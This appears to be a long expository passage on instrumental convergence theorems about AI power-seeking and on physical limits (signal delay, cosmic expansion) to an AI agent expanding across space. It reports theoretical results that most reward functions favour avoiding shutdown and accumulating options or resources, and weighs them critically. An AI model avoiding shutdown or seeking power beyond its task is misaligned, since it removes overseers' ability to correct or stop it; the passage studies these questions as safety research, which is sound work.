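Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it acts optimally from $s$ onwards. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

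If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The share of goals that favour a choice of two outcomes over a single one also happens to be 2/3, but power measures average reward, so it changes with the scale of the rewards. If rewards ranged from 0 to 10, the power would be about 6.7, while the share of goals would still be 2/3.

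The main theorem compares two actions that lead into separate parts of the environment. If one part contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other, going to the larger part gives more power and is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, across all the ways of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger part as favour the smaller one. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

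The result depends on not knowing the agent's goal, or at least on counting possible goals as someone who didn't know it would. If the agent is rewarded only for being shut down, then by the same definition, shutdown gives it the most power it can have.

### Options and territory

An agent can keep its options open without occupying territory. If it could settle a neighbouring star system whenever it liked, it already has that option. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result. If an agent can move between two states in a single step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A patient agent therefore gains almost no power from moving into a territory it could enter and leave at will.

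An agent has a stronger reason to occupy a place early if it might lose the option, for example because a rival would get there first. But occupying a place can also remove options. An agent that has burned a star's matter for fuel can no longer leave the star untouched or use the matter for something better later. Whether expansion increases power in this sense depends on which options it opens and closes, and the theorem doesn't establish which. Turner and colleagues' proofs are about options. As Thorstad points out, they only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

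Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting to agents that aren't optimal, which matters because trained AI systems never are. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if every setting that leads to $A$ has a rearrangement that leads to $B$ instead. If each such setting has $n$ of these rearrangements, and all the rearranged settings are different, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$. The 2021 paper covered only the case $n = 1$.

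The theorem can apply to a simple decision procedure. In one example, Pac-Man's behavior depends on a setting from one to six. He runs into the ghost if the setting is one and escapes otherwise, so he survives under five of the six settings even though he has no utility function. If he ran into the ghost under every setting, the procedure wouldn't be retargetable and the theorem wouldn't apply.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which they give the player five possible first moves. If an agent picks the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to go left, right or up, or to jump, as lead it to go down. Their warm-up example shows that the counting doesn't depend on power, since an agent that jumps doesn't necessarily have more control over the game than one that goes down. To apply the theorem to resources,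 somebody has to argue separately that agents with more resources can reach a larger set of outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, since people want general systems that can do many tasks. That seems plausible, but a developer who can direct a system towards many goals can also direct it towards modest ones, and we can't tell which settings developers will choose by counting the possible ones.

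### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney wants a result that doesn't depend on discounted rewards or on a universe made of regions. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome, so each position in the tree has a set of available lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, but an observer knows nothing about its utility function and treats it as a random draw. The draw favours no outcome, excludes no region of possible utility functions, and has zero probability of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally.

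A way of ranking positions can then be convergent to three different degrees, depending on what a random agent does when it has to choose between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one:

| Kind of convergence | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| Weak | It is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position |
| Strict | It is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position |
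| Absolute | It chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1 |

The next step is to rank positions by power. One position has more power than another in the sense of *inclusion* if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. In the more demanding sense of *interiority*, the stronger position must extend the set of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can always do a little better than it could from the weaker position, whatever it wants. Tarsney proves that power as inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent, and that power as interiority is absolutely convergent.

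For example, suppose an agent faces outcomes X, Y and Z, each with a probability of one third, and an upgrade would let it shift up to ten percentage points of probability from Y to X. If ties between X and Y have zero probability, half of all random agents prefer X and choose the upgrade. The other half neither gain nor lose from it. Tarsney assumes that agents choose at random between equally good options, so half of this group also take the upgrade, for a total of 75%. A better upgrade would let the agent shift ten points between any two outcomes. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes can benefit from this one, so a random agent takes it with probability 1 and would even run a small risk to get it.

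Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can provide the more demanding kind of power, because they help an agent with whatever it sets out to do. But he says that treating resources as useful for *any* end "involves quite a bit of idealization". Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Someone who pursues a fortune, for instance, may lose the chance of a quiet private life, so wealth doesn't give them every option they had before. Tarsney accepts that these two definitions can rarely, if ever, rank the options real agents face, but he defends the results as useful approximations.

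Power in his sense doesn't require possessions either. He describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings without owning or controlling anything. Similarly, an agent among people who do whatever it asks might have a great deal of power and very little territory.

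### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can both rank every possible position and be convergent if the observer knows nothing more about the agent's goals. His proof uses a choice between two abilities. One lets the agent eliminate any single outcome and leaves the others equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

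With four outcomes, eliminating one gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. Boosting one gives it a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. Which is better depends on how easily the outcomes satisfy the agent:

| Agent | Expected utility from eliminating an outcome | Expected utility from boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
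| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please benefits more from the ability to prevent the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please benefits more from the ability to make the one good outcome likelier, so neither ability is more powerful for agents in general. The same problem could arise when an AI chooses between fortifying its home and sending machines to explore other star systems.

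Tarsney's exception for agents close to absolute power follows from the same definitions. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so its position includes every lottery that any other position offers, and the ranking problem disappears. No agent is likely to become that powerful, but expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects most expected-utility maximisers to find it tempting unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. He expects convergence to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope to get close to absolute power.

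### Agents that ignore distant outcomes

None of this gives an agent a reason to control things it doesn't care about. Suppose two outcomes differ only in whether a distant galaxy is full of machines. An agent with a purely local goal gives them the same utility, so being able to shift probability from one to the other adds nothing to its expected utility. Tarsney's theorem about interiority still applies to this agent, because a position that extends its options in every direction also gives it more control over its home, but the agent values only that part of the extra power.

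Counting goals can hide this. Suppose an agent can stay at home, which leads to one outcome, or launch probes, which lets it choose among 999 arrangements of a distant galaxy. By the Pac-Man calculation, 99.9% of randomly drawn goals favour launching the probes. But if all thousand outcomes leave the agent's home unchanged, an agent that cares only about its home is indifferent between them, and even the slightest drawback to launching will keep it at home.

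A random draw would also almost never produce such an agent. If utilities come from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform one, the probability that two outcomes have exactly the same utility is zero. A distribution that produces ties would scatter them without regard to geography, because it treats all outcomes alike. A theorem about most goals is therefore a poor guide to local agents, which a developer might still build on purpose.

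### Does random choice favour acquiring resources?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023). He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He assumes that an observer would expect every possible history of the world to satisfy Sia equally well, and that learning how much she likes one history gives no information about how much she likes another. It follows that, given any two courses of action, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

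With three or more options, the probabilities can differ, and Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. A guaranteed outcome may suit her extremely well or extremely badly, but the value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to lie closer to the middle and is less likely to be the best option. The effect can be small. In one example with three options, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

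Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires. If Sia changes what she wants, her later self will make the remaining choices, and those choices will probably suit her present desires less well. He finds a third bias, towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose one of nine later prizes. The chance that today's prize is the one she wants most is only one in ten, so she will probably wait.

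Gallow doesn't think this last bias makes her seek survival or resources. In his example, she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing offers more possible later choices, so random desires often favour it even though it may kill her. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources and sees no reason to think that acquiring them usually leaves less to chance.

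A commenter on the draft objected that none of Gallow's models contains an action resembling resource acquisition, so they can't show that such actions lack a special appeal. The commenter proposed a world that an agent can edit over a million time steps. The agent could spend the first step improving its technology and then make much larger edits in the remaining steps. Given any two complete plans, each might still be as likely as the other to be preferable, as Gallow says. But comparing plans in pairs doesn't show whether the *best* plan usually begins with the improvement, which is the relevant question.

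A much smaller example shows that the disagreement depends on which goals the agent is assumed to have. An agent has two moves to change a counter that starts at zero. It can use each move to raise or lower the counter by 1, or it can spend the first move building a tool and use the second to raise or lower the counter by 3. Without the tool it can finish at −2, 0 or 2, and with the tool it can finish at −3 or 3. If it wants the counter to be as high as possible, or as low as possible, it should build the tool. If it instead values each of the five possible final numbers independently at random, building the tool is best only two times in five.

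So whether the tool is convergent depends largely on whether agents value similar outcomes similarly, which Gallow's independence assumption rules out. The commenter's objection seems right for goals like "as high as possible", which resemble many goals people have, but it doesn't apply to an agent that wants the counter to stay near zero. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes work against each other in the commenter's world. More plans begin with actions that open up later choices, but those plans may leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

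### From most goals to actual agents

Thorstad objects that theorems of this kind fall well short of showing that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Turner and colleagues and Tarsney go beyond showing that power is useful, since their results also address what idealised agents would choose. But an agent could choose more options over fewer when both are available and still want very few. None of these results quantifies how much power an agent would seek before it stopped.

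He also argues that the counting depends too heavily on how someone divides up the possible states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland, which agents can enter but never leave, and where they do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions favour going there. If agents would behave that way, people could make them safe by offering them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same, then the number of states isn't a good guide to behaviour, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

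Dreamland is just as much a problem for predictions about space. A modeller could represent an uninhabited galaxy as one state or as a billion. Counting states gives very different results in each case, but an agent that cares only about its home would behave the same way in both.

Thorstad also argues that counting the rearranged goals doesn't show how likely an agent is to have them. Suppose he could help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks a capable AI with reasonably good training could likewise reliably end up with decent values, even if most rearrangements of those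 values would be terrible.

This seems right for systems whose training has a strong and predictable influence on their goals. It is less reassuring if training leaves a lot to chance, and Turner and colleagues' model can't show how much because it doesn't include training. Tarsney similarly concedes that he has given no argument that the final goals of actual AI agents will be random or close to it.

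### Resources only as a means

All of these theorems treat resources or options as means from the start. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, utility depends on the states of the regions, not on the pool of resources. An agent that valued the pool itself would need an extra term in its utility function, and none of their theorems includes one. Turner and colleagues, Tarsney and Gallow allow for almost any goal, so they allow for such an agent in principle, but only as one random draw among many.

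Tarsney comes closest to addressing whether agents would seek power for its own sake. He finds it natural to suppose that, to an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences, an intrinsic aversion to seeking power is as likely as an intrinsic attraction to it. This is an assumption rather than a proven result. The proofs show when acquiring resources or keeping options open would serve some other goal, but not whether any agent would want expansion for its own sake.

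## How signal delay limits a single mind or closely linked society

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, resources from every region reach a common pool at the next time step, however far away the region is. Real agents would have to wait, because *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between two places, is at least the distance divided by the speed of light. There are good physical reasons to think that a fast, unified mind would have to be small, but it is harder to show that an agent with such a mind would leave the rest of space alone.

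### Distance for a fast mind

Let $k$ be the *speed-up* of an artificial mind, meaning how many times faster than a human it thinks. A signal that crosses a distance $d$ at the speed of light $c$ then arrives after a subjective delay of

$$k\,\frac{d}{c},$$

which is how much thinking time the mind has had in the meantime. At a speed-up of one million, a subjective year passes in about 30 seconds, and light covers only 300 metres per subjective second, a little less than sound covers in air. At a speed-up of one billion, light covers 30 centimetres per subjective second.

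| Signal from Earth to | Actual delay | Subjective delay at a speed-up of one million | Subjective delay at a speed-up of one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The far side of the planet | 0.07 seconds | 19 hours | 2 years |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days | 41 years |
| The Sun | 8.3 minutes | 16 years | 16,000 years |
| The nearest star | 4.25 years | 4.25 million years | 4.25 billion years |

Two minds running a million times faster than human minds, on opposite sides of the Earth, would experience a delay of a day and a half between a question and its answer, so their exchanges would be more like letters than conversation. A commentary in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) gives slow messages as one reason to doubt that cooperation between civilisations could keep growing to ever larger scales. Very fast minds would face the same difficulty on a single planet.

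People consider such large speed-ups because electronics is much faster than the brain. Neurons take around a millisecond per cycle. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) cites transistors that switched in 7.8 picoseconds, over a hundred million times faster. But a thought takes many steps, so switching speed alone doesn't show how fast a whole mind could run.

### How large one mind can be

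To measure how spread out a system is, Sandberg uses the ratio

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{time per step}}.$$

$S$ is roughly the number of steps one part of a mind or society can complete while it waits for a signal from another. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second and its cycle takes a millisecond, so $S$ is about 1. When $S$ is much larger, the parts must either slow down to stay synchronised or work with old information.

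The human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. A humanlike software mind running at normal speed could therefore extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before signal delays began to slow it down. This limit shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, to 30 metres for a mind a million times faster and 3 centimetres for one a billion times faster.

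A larger machine has room for more processors and memory, but gravity and heat limit how tightly an agent can pack them. Sandberg estimates that a solid diamond sphere would collapse under its own weight if its radius were more than about 9,760 kilometres. Halving the density doubles the possible radius and quadruples the mass, so the machine gains computing power, but signals take longer to cross it.

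Heat usually limits a computer's size more tightly than signal delay does. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he considers a spherical computer that cools only by radiating from its surface. Its volume grows faster than its surface, so a larger sphere has to produce less heat per cubic metre. One design could have a radius of only 470 metres at full speed. Slowing it to about 3% of that speed would cut its heat output per cubic metre a thousandfold and allow a radius of 470 kilometres. By his scaling rules, the larger machine would do about 30 million times as many computations per second, but it would consist of about 30,000 times as many units that could each stay internally synchronised. An agent that wants the most computation therefore has a reason to build large, slow machines, while one that wants fast, unified thought has a reason to keep its machines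 small.

The 1999 paper also describes three imaginary machines near the limits of known physics:

| Machine | Form | Typical delay between distant parts | Steps each part completes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Diamond-like sphere, 9,000 km in radius | 0.04 seconds | $4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Uranos | Swarm around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun | 660 seconds | $7 \times 10^{14}$ |
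| Chronos | 100 km sphere of quark matter | 0.0003 seconds | $3 \times 10^{20}$ |

Chronos is the most speculative, since nobody knows whether quark matter can hold stable structures. It is also the smallest, but its parts are the most isolated from one another because they run so fast. Uranos has the longest delays and the most sunlight. Erasing information takes energy, and on Sandberg's figures Uranos could erase about thirty trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus.

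He doesn't think that a large $S$ makes a unified mind impossible. In the brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level systems step in when needed. He conjectures that a mind with more such layers could be much larger and still be unified at the top, although its top layer would be very slow. This extrapolates from one example, with an $S$ of about 1, to a mind with an $S$ of several hundred trillion.

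According to Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, a mind powered by an enormous black hole would face signal delays of days to years, compared with about ten minutes for one around a Sun-like star. They suggest that these delays may matter more than available power in determining whether the result is one coherent intelligence or a loose federation of smaller ones.

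Their figures also show that a more powerful energy source can make unity harder, because components must be farther from it and signals between them take longer. To stay at room temperature, components would have to be about 3.3 light-years from a black hole of a million solar masses that is taking in matter very fast, but they could be as close as 14 light-hours to the much dimmer one at the centre of the Milky Way.

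Slow reactions matter most to an agent with rivals. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that an agent's physical extent limits how fast it can respond as a whole. The agent can partly avoid this limit by placing copies of itself in distant regions in advance to react to local events. But if the link between the copies fails, they must either wait or act on information that may differ from one copy to another. Computer scientists have proved a version of this trade-off for networks of computers. Takahashi concludes that making more copies can't increase an agent's advantage over its rivals indefinitely. The argument applies to copies that have to act quickly and in agreement, and much less to a machine that only collects sunlight.

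### City-states and empires

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) includes limits of this kind in his case against interstellar expansion, *Against the Empire*. He compares two deliberately simplified models of an advanced civilisation. An *empire-state* spreads among the stars, uses the resources of a large volume of space and treats any limits to growth as easy to overcome. A *city-state* tries to do everything, above all computation, as efficiently as possible. It stays compact because latency, limited bandwidth and noise would make it less efficient if it grew beyond some critical size.

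Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and noise is interference that forces the sender to use more power or more careful coding. As Sandberg notes, a civilisation can ease both problems by spending more on equipment, but it can't shorten the delay set by the speed of light.

Ćirković doesn't calculate the critical size, which would depend on what the civilisation was trying to do. One that needed quick joint decisions would reach it early, while one that wanted the largest possible total of computation might never reach it. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, an earlier paper by Ćirković and Bradbury, states the underlying assumption that advanced civilisations will tend to maximise the efficiency of their information processing, however much they differ in other ways. Ćirković and Bradbury call this their most controversial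 assumption. They also suggest that in a sufficiently complex civilisation, it is very hard to separate an intelligent part from the whole by a distance at which latency matters. That is plausible for a part that depends on constant contact with the rest, but not for a machine designed to work alone.

Even a compact civilisation might relocate. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so the same energy allows more computation in a colder place. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect advanced civilisations to migrate towards the cold outskirts of the Galaxy, stopping where matter becomes too scarce.

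Ćirković's city-state can also bring material home from nearby planetary systems and send small probes to monitor the Galaxy. Mining a neighbouring system is expansion as defined here, even if nobody settles there, so his two models differ partly in how far expansion goes and what form it takes.

Ćirković argues that a city-state would need little from outside. Nuclear fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, and he estimates that the gravitational field of a stellar remnant, such as a white dwarf or black hole, offers at least ten times more. An efficient civilisation could live on local resources for an extremely long time. This is a good reason for restraint if its goals can be fully satisfied, but if they are open-ended, a second star would still provide additional energy. Ćirković also argues that machines would lack the evolved motives behind human colonisation,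 but that argument doesn't depend on signal delay.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) draws a different conclusion from the same delays. Colonies can't act together as a single culture if messages between them take longer than cultures take to change, so the paper predicts that a species will divide into more and more civilisations as it spreads. On this view, the delays make a galactic empire impossible to govern, but they don't prevent anyone from settling the Galaxy.

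### Work that needs little conversation

How much a distant computer helps depends on the structure of the task. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) distinguishes the total amount of computation in a task from its *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that each need the previous step's result. Adding up a long list of numbers has a short critical path, because many processors can add pairs at once and then combine the partial sums. Calculating how three bodies move under each other's gravity is much harder to divide, because each position depends on earlier ones.

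Suppose an agent has a computation that would take its home machine $T = 1{,}000$ years, and an equally fast machine already exists 4.25 light-years away. A signal takes $D = 8.5$ years to get there and back. If the agent gives $x$ years of the work to the distant machine, the home machine finishes its own share after $T - x$ years, and the distant results arrive after $D + x$ years. The best division makes these times equal, so the whole job takes

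$$\frac{T + D}{2} = \frac{1{,}000 + 8.5}{2} \approx 504 \text{ years}.$$

Sharing saves time whenever the job would otherwise take longer than the 8.5-year round trip ($T > D$). With ninety-nine distant machines instead of one, the job would take about 18 years.

The agent may have to build the distant machine first. If it sends a probe with the instructions at a tenth of the speed of light, and the probe then spends 50 years building the machine, the job takes about 548 years, which still saves a lot of time.

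These results assume that the work divides completely and that sending the data takes no extra time. If the steps in the first half of the job must be done in sequence, two machines take about 754 years, and even a hundred take 513. Frequent communication also slows the work. If two machines both stop whenever they exchange results, each exchange adds 4.25 years, and about 117 exchanges cancel the 500 years that dividing the work could save.

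Faster machines make distant help less useful for any particular job. A machine a million times faster would finish the same thousand-year computation in under nine hours, long before anything could come back from another star. At that speed, sharing saves time only on jobs that would have taken the original machine more than 8.5 million years. Almost nothing we would recognise as ordinary thinking takes that long, but an agent that wants to find as many mathematical proofs as possible would always have enough work to share.

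Other benefits of expansion require even less communication. If a distant mine sends home one cargo a year, the delay postpones the first delivery, but after that a cargo still arrives every year. Energy is harder to send home, but machines can use it there to refine materials or run computations. A backup near another star would always be at least 4.25 years out of date, or 4.25 million subjective years at a speed-up of one million. If the original were destroyed, the backup could still pursue the agent's final goal, as long as it still had that goal. An agent that doesn't care where its goal is achieved, such as one whose goal is to make diamonds, may not need anything sent back.

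An agent might expand even if its mind must be compact. The parts of a mind have to be close together only if they need to exchange information quickly, and an agent can own a great deal that isn't part of its mind. A mining company, for example, can operate on many continents even if its directors all work on one floor.

### Waiting

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* argues that a civilisation could have slow layers as well as fast ones. The universe might seem frozen to individual members but move at a convenient speed for the civilisation as a whole. This answers the claim, sometimes made, that a very fast civilisation would lose interest in the outside world because events there would seem so slow.

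A software mind could also slow itself down. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) points out that a mind running on a computer can make a journey subjectively shorter by lowering the computer's clock speed, and that some minds might choose to hibernate. At a thousandth of human speed, a signal from the nearest star would seem to take about a day and a half. Slowing down could be dangerous for an agent with fast rivals nearby, but it could slow only the process that deals with distant machines and keep the others at full speed.

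The claim also assumes that an artificial agent would share the human dislike of waiting. People get bored, and they may die before a long project produces results. An agent without those problems could launch a probe and think about something else until it heard back. The wait would affect its decision only if delay made its final goal harder to achieve or if it valued later benefits less, for example by discounting them over subjective time. Even if most fast agents were impatient, a few patient ones might be enough for expansion to happen.

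An agent that refused to wait could also hardly build a new data centre on Earth. At a speed-up of one million, letting concrete harden for one day takes about 2,700 subjective years.

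## How cosmic distance and discounting limit what expansion returns

Because space is expanding, a message or cargo sent home from far enough away will never arrive, however long the agent is willing to wait. For any agent whose goal is at home, this limit on useful expansion is billions of light-years away. Discounting can set a much nearer limit, even inside the solar system, because an agent may value later benefits so much less than earlier ones that a distant star isn't worth even a small effort now.

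### Distance in an expanding universe

Distant galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is growing, so the distances to them increase over time. Cosmologists factor out this expansion by using *comoving distance*, which is the actual distance at time $t$ divided by the *scale factor* $a(t)$, the scale of space at that time relative to today. A galaxy 10 billion light-years away now will be 20 billion light-years away once space has doubled in scale, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light-years.

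Light covers less and less comoving distance per year as space stretches. A signal that leaves today, at time $t_0$, can cover a total comoving distance of

$$R_{\max} = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c}{a(t)}\,dt.$$

If the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, $a(t)$ grows so fast that this total is finite. It is the distance to the *cosmic event horizon*, the farthest that anything sent from here today can ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the horizon at 16.5 billion light-years. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, less than 5% of those within observable range. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

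Gravity holds some galaxies together despite the expansion of the universe. The Milky Way and 54 others form the Local Group and will stay within reach of one another, but everything outside the group will eventually be out of reach. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years even light will be unable to travel from the Local Group to its nearest neighbours.

Even at the speed of light, a traveller who wants to come back can go only about 8.2 billion light-years, half the distance to the horizon. *Basic geometric and kinematic features of the Standard Cosmological Model* (2017) derives the same halving for a radio message and its reply. Range shrinks in proportion to speed, so a probe that averages a tenth of the speed of light can travel only a tenth as far and reach a thousandth as much matter. The expansion of the universe also slows a coasting probe, so Ord suggests maintaining the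 average speed by breaking the journey into many shorter trips and accelerating again at the start of each.

### How many signals a colony can exchange with home

The physicist S. Jay Olson turned these limits into a simple budget. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, takes the horizon distance as 16.6 billion light-years, using slightly different cosmological parameters from Ord's. Every stage of a project uses up the comoving distance that light could have covered in the meantime. Let $v$ be the speed of the probes as a fraction of the speed of light. Founding a colony at comoving distance $R$ then uses $R/v$ of the budget, and each signal between the colony and home uses another $R$. The two can exchange $n$ signals only if

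$$\frac{R}{v} + nR \le 16.6 \text{ billion light-years},$$

so the greatest distance at which $n$ signals are possible is

$$R_n = \frac{16.6\,v}{1+nv} \text{ billion light-years}.$$

Here $n$ counts single one-way signals. With $n=1$ the colony can report that it exists, and with $n=2$ it can also get an answer.

Take probes that travel at half the speed of light. They can eventually settle galaxies up to $R_0 = 8.3$ billion light-years away. A colony can report home only from within $R_1 = 16.6 \times 0.5 / 1.5$, or about 5.5 billion light-years, and can get an answer only from within about 4.2 billion. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share of the settled volume that can ever report home is

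$$\frac{1}{(1+v)^3} = \frac{1}{1.5^3} \approx 30\%.$$

The other 70% consists of colonies that home will never hear from. Olson's formula gives the following results at other speeds:

| Speed of probes (fraction of light speed) | Farthest colony (billion light-years) | Farthest colony that can signal home (billion light-years) | Share of volume that can never signal home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 25% |
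| 0.26 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| Close to 1 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 87.5% |

Faster probes do extend the region that can report home. They extend the silent region much more.

Nearby colonies could exchange far more signals with home than distant ones. A colony in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group at about 6 million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 signals with the Milky Way, enough for nearly 1,400 questions and their answers. A colony in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange only about 70 signals.

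A colony near the limit could contribute little. Suppose probes at half light speed settle a galaxy 5 billion light-years away. The journey uses 10 billion light-years of the budget and the last message home uses 5 billion, which leaves 1.6 billion for the colony's work in between. With Ord's parameters, that is very roughly five billion years, after which nothing the colony does can affect home. This period is shorter for colonies farther out and reaches zero at 5.5 billion light-years.

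Messages sent near the end of the period would also be hard to read, because the expansion of space stretches light as it travels. Ord cites a calculation that after about 2 trillion years, even gamma rays from outside the Local Group would arrive with wavelengths too long for any possible detector. The practical limit must therefore be somewhat closer than Olson's formula gives.

Matter is harder to bring home than information. If cargo ships travel no faster than the probes did, a round trip uses at least $2R/v$ of the budget, so at half light speed no cargo from beyond 4.15 billion light-years can arrive. At any speed, cargo can return only from within half the radius of the settled region, which encloses one eighth of its volume.

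### What the silent colonies are worth to a local agent

Olson applies his result to Bostrom's argument that an agent with a purely local goal would still harvest distant stars to build computers and defences for its home. He concludes that such an agent gains nothing by expanding beyond $R_1$. Since settling another galaxy always takes some effort, the agent would presumably stop there.

Saying that the benefit is exactly zero is a much stronger claim than saying it is "steeply diminishing", Bostrom's phrase, because a benefit of zero doesn't justify even the smallest sacrifice.

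Computers built beyond $R_1$ make no difference to home, since their results would never arrive. The same is true of defences, though less obviously, because a fortress can be useful without sending anything back. Suppose an agent builds a fortress beyond $R_1$ to stop a hostile fleet. If the fleet passes after the fortress is ready, it is already too late to reach home, even at the speed of light. If it passes earlier, the fortress isn't there to stop it.

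The fleet could instead attack colonies closer in, which do send things home, but that doesn't help the case for a fortress either. The effects of the attack would still have to travel from the colony to home, and a journey with a stop on the way can't be faster than light travelling directly. Home would receive everything the colony sent before the attack, and anything it would have sent afterwards would have arrived too late anyway.

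A local agent might still launch probes into the silent region if somebody at home paid it to. Its benefit would be the payment, which it could receive before the probes left the solar system.

However, expansion could still be useful across an enormous region within Olson's limit. At half light speed, $R_1$ is one third of the distance to the horizon, so a sphere of that radius contains one twenty-seventh of the galaxies within the horizon, or about 740 million. An agent would need some other reason to stop at its own solar system, or even its own galaxy. Bostrom's argument must drop the word "indefinitely" because of the horizon, but the horizon doesn't undermine the rest of it.

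Ord gives a reason to expect much smaller returns from most of those galaxies, at least if the agent wants computation. Computation can use less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling as it expands, so an agent gains by waiting. But computers in other galactic groups have to finish and send their results before the groups lose contact, in about 150 billion years. By then the universe will be a few thousand times colder than today. Ord estimates that after 500 billion years it will be about a billion times colder than that. A billion galaxies that had to send their results home early might therefore contribute no more computation than one galaxy that waited.

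He treats this as an upper bound on what waiting could achieve, since hardware may never work reliably at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy. The prospect of waiting also weakens only the case for *computing* far away. An agent that planned to compute in the cold future would still want to bring home as much fuel as possible before the other galaxies became unreachable. Ord suggests that a civilisation could gather the matter of at most about 2 billion galaxies in one place, a generous upper bound that ignores what the gathering would use up. Nobody knows how to move a galaxy, so for a local agent the value of distant galaxies depends heavily on engineering that may not be possible.

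An agent whose goal concerns itself rather than a particular place could move. The Virgo cluster, about 50 million light-years away, has around 1,000 galaxies bound together by gravity, compared with 55 in the Local Group. An agent that wanted the longest possible future for itself might do well to settle there before the expansion of the universe made the trip impossible, but the same limits would then apply around its new home.

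### Goals that reach beyond the limit

Whether anyone at home ever learns of the result doesn't matter to an agent with a location-neutral goal, such as making diamonds. The 70% of colonies that can never report back therefore account for 70% of what the agent achieves. Olson compares this to caring about distant descendants. People may have children partly for support in old age, but many also want to leave a better world for great-great-grandchildren who can't support them.

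How far an agent expands could, in principle, reveal what kind of goal it has. With probes at half light speed, a local agent should stop by 5.5 billion light-years, while a location-neutral one should continue to 8.3 billion. But nobody at home could ever observe the difference, because light from colonies between those distances would never reach them.

Expansion past the limit doesn't require a location-neutral goal. Olson points out that it would also continue if the settlers of each new galaxy had their own reason to settle the next one. The nearest empty galaxy might be only a few million light-years from the frontier, close enough that settlers there could send back useful things for a very long time. Each step could then be purely a means to local ends, even though the civilisation as a whole expanded far beyond anything that could benefit its founders. Olson adds that this kind of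 expansion would survive changes in the colonies' values, whereas stopping at $R_1$ would require the colonies to stay loyal to a home they could barely communicate with.

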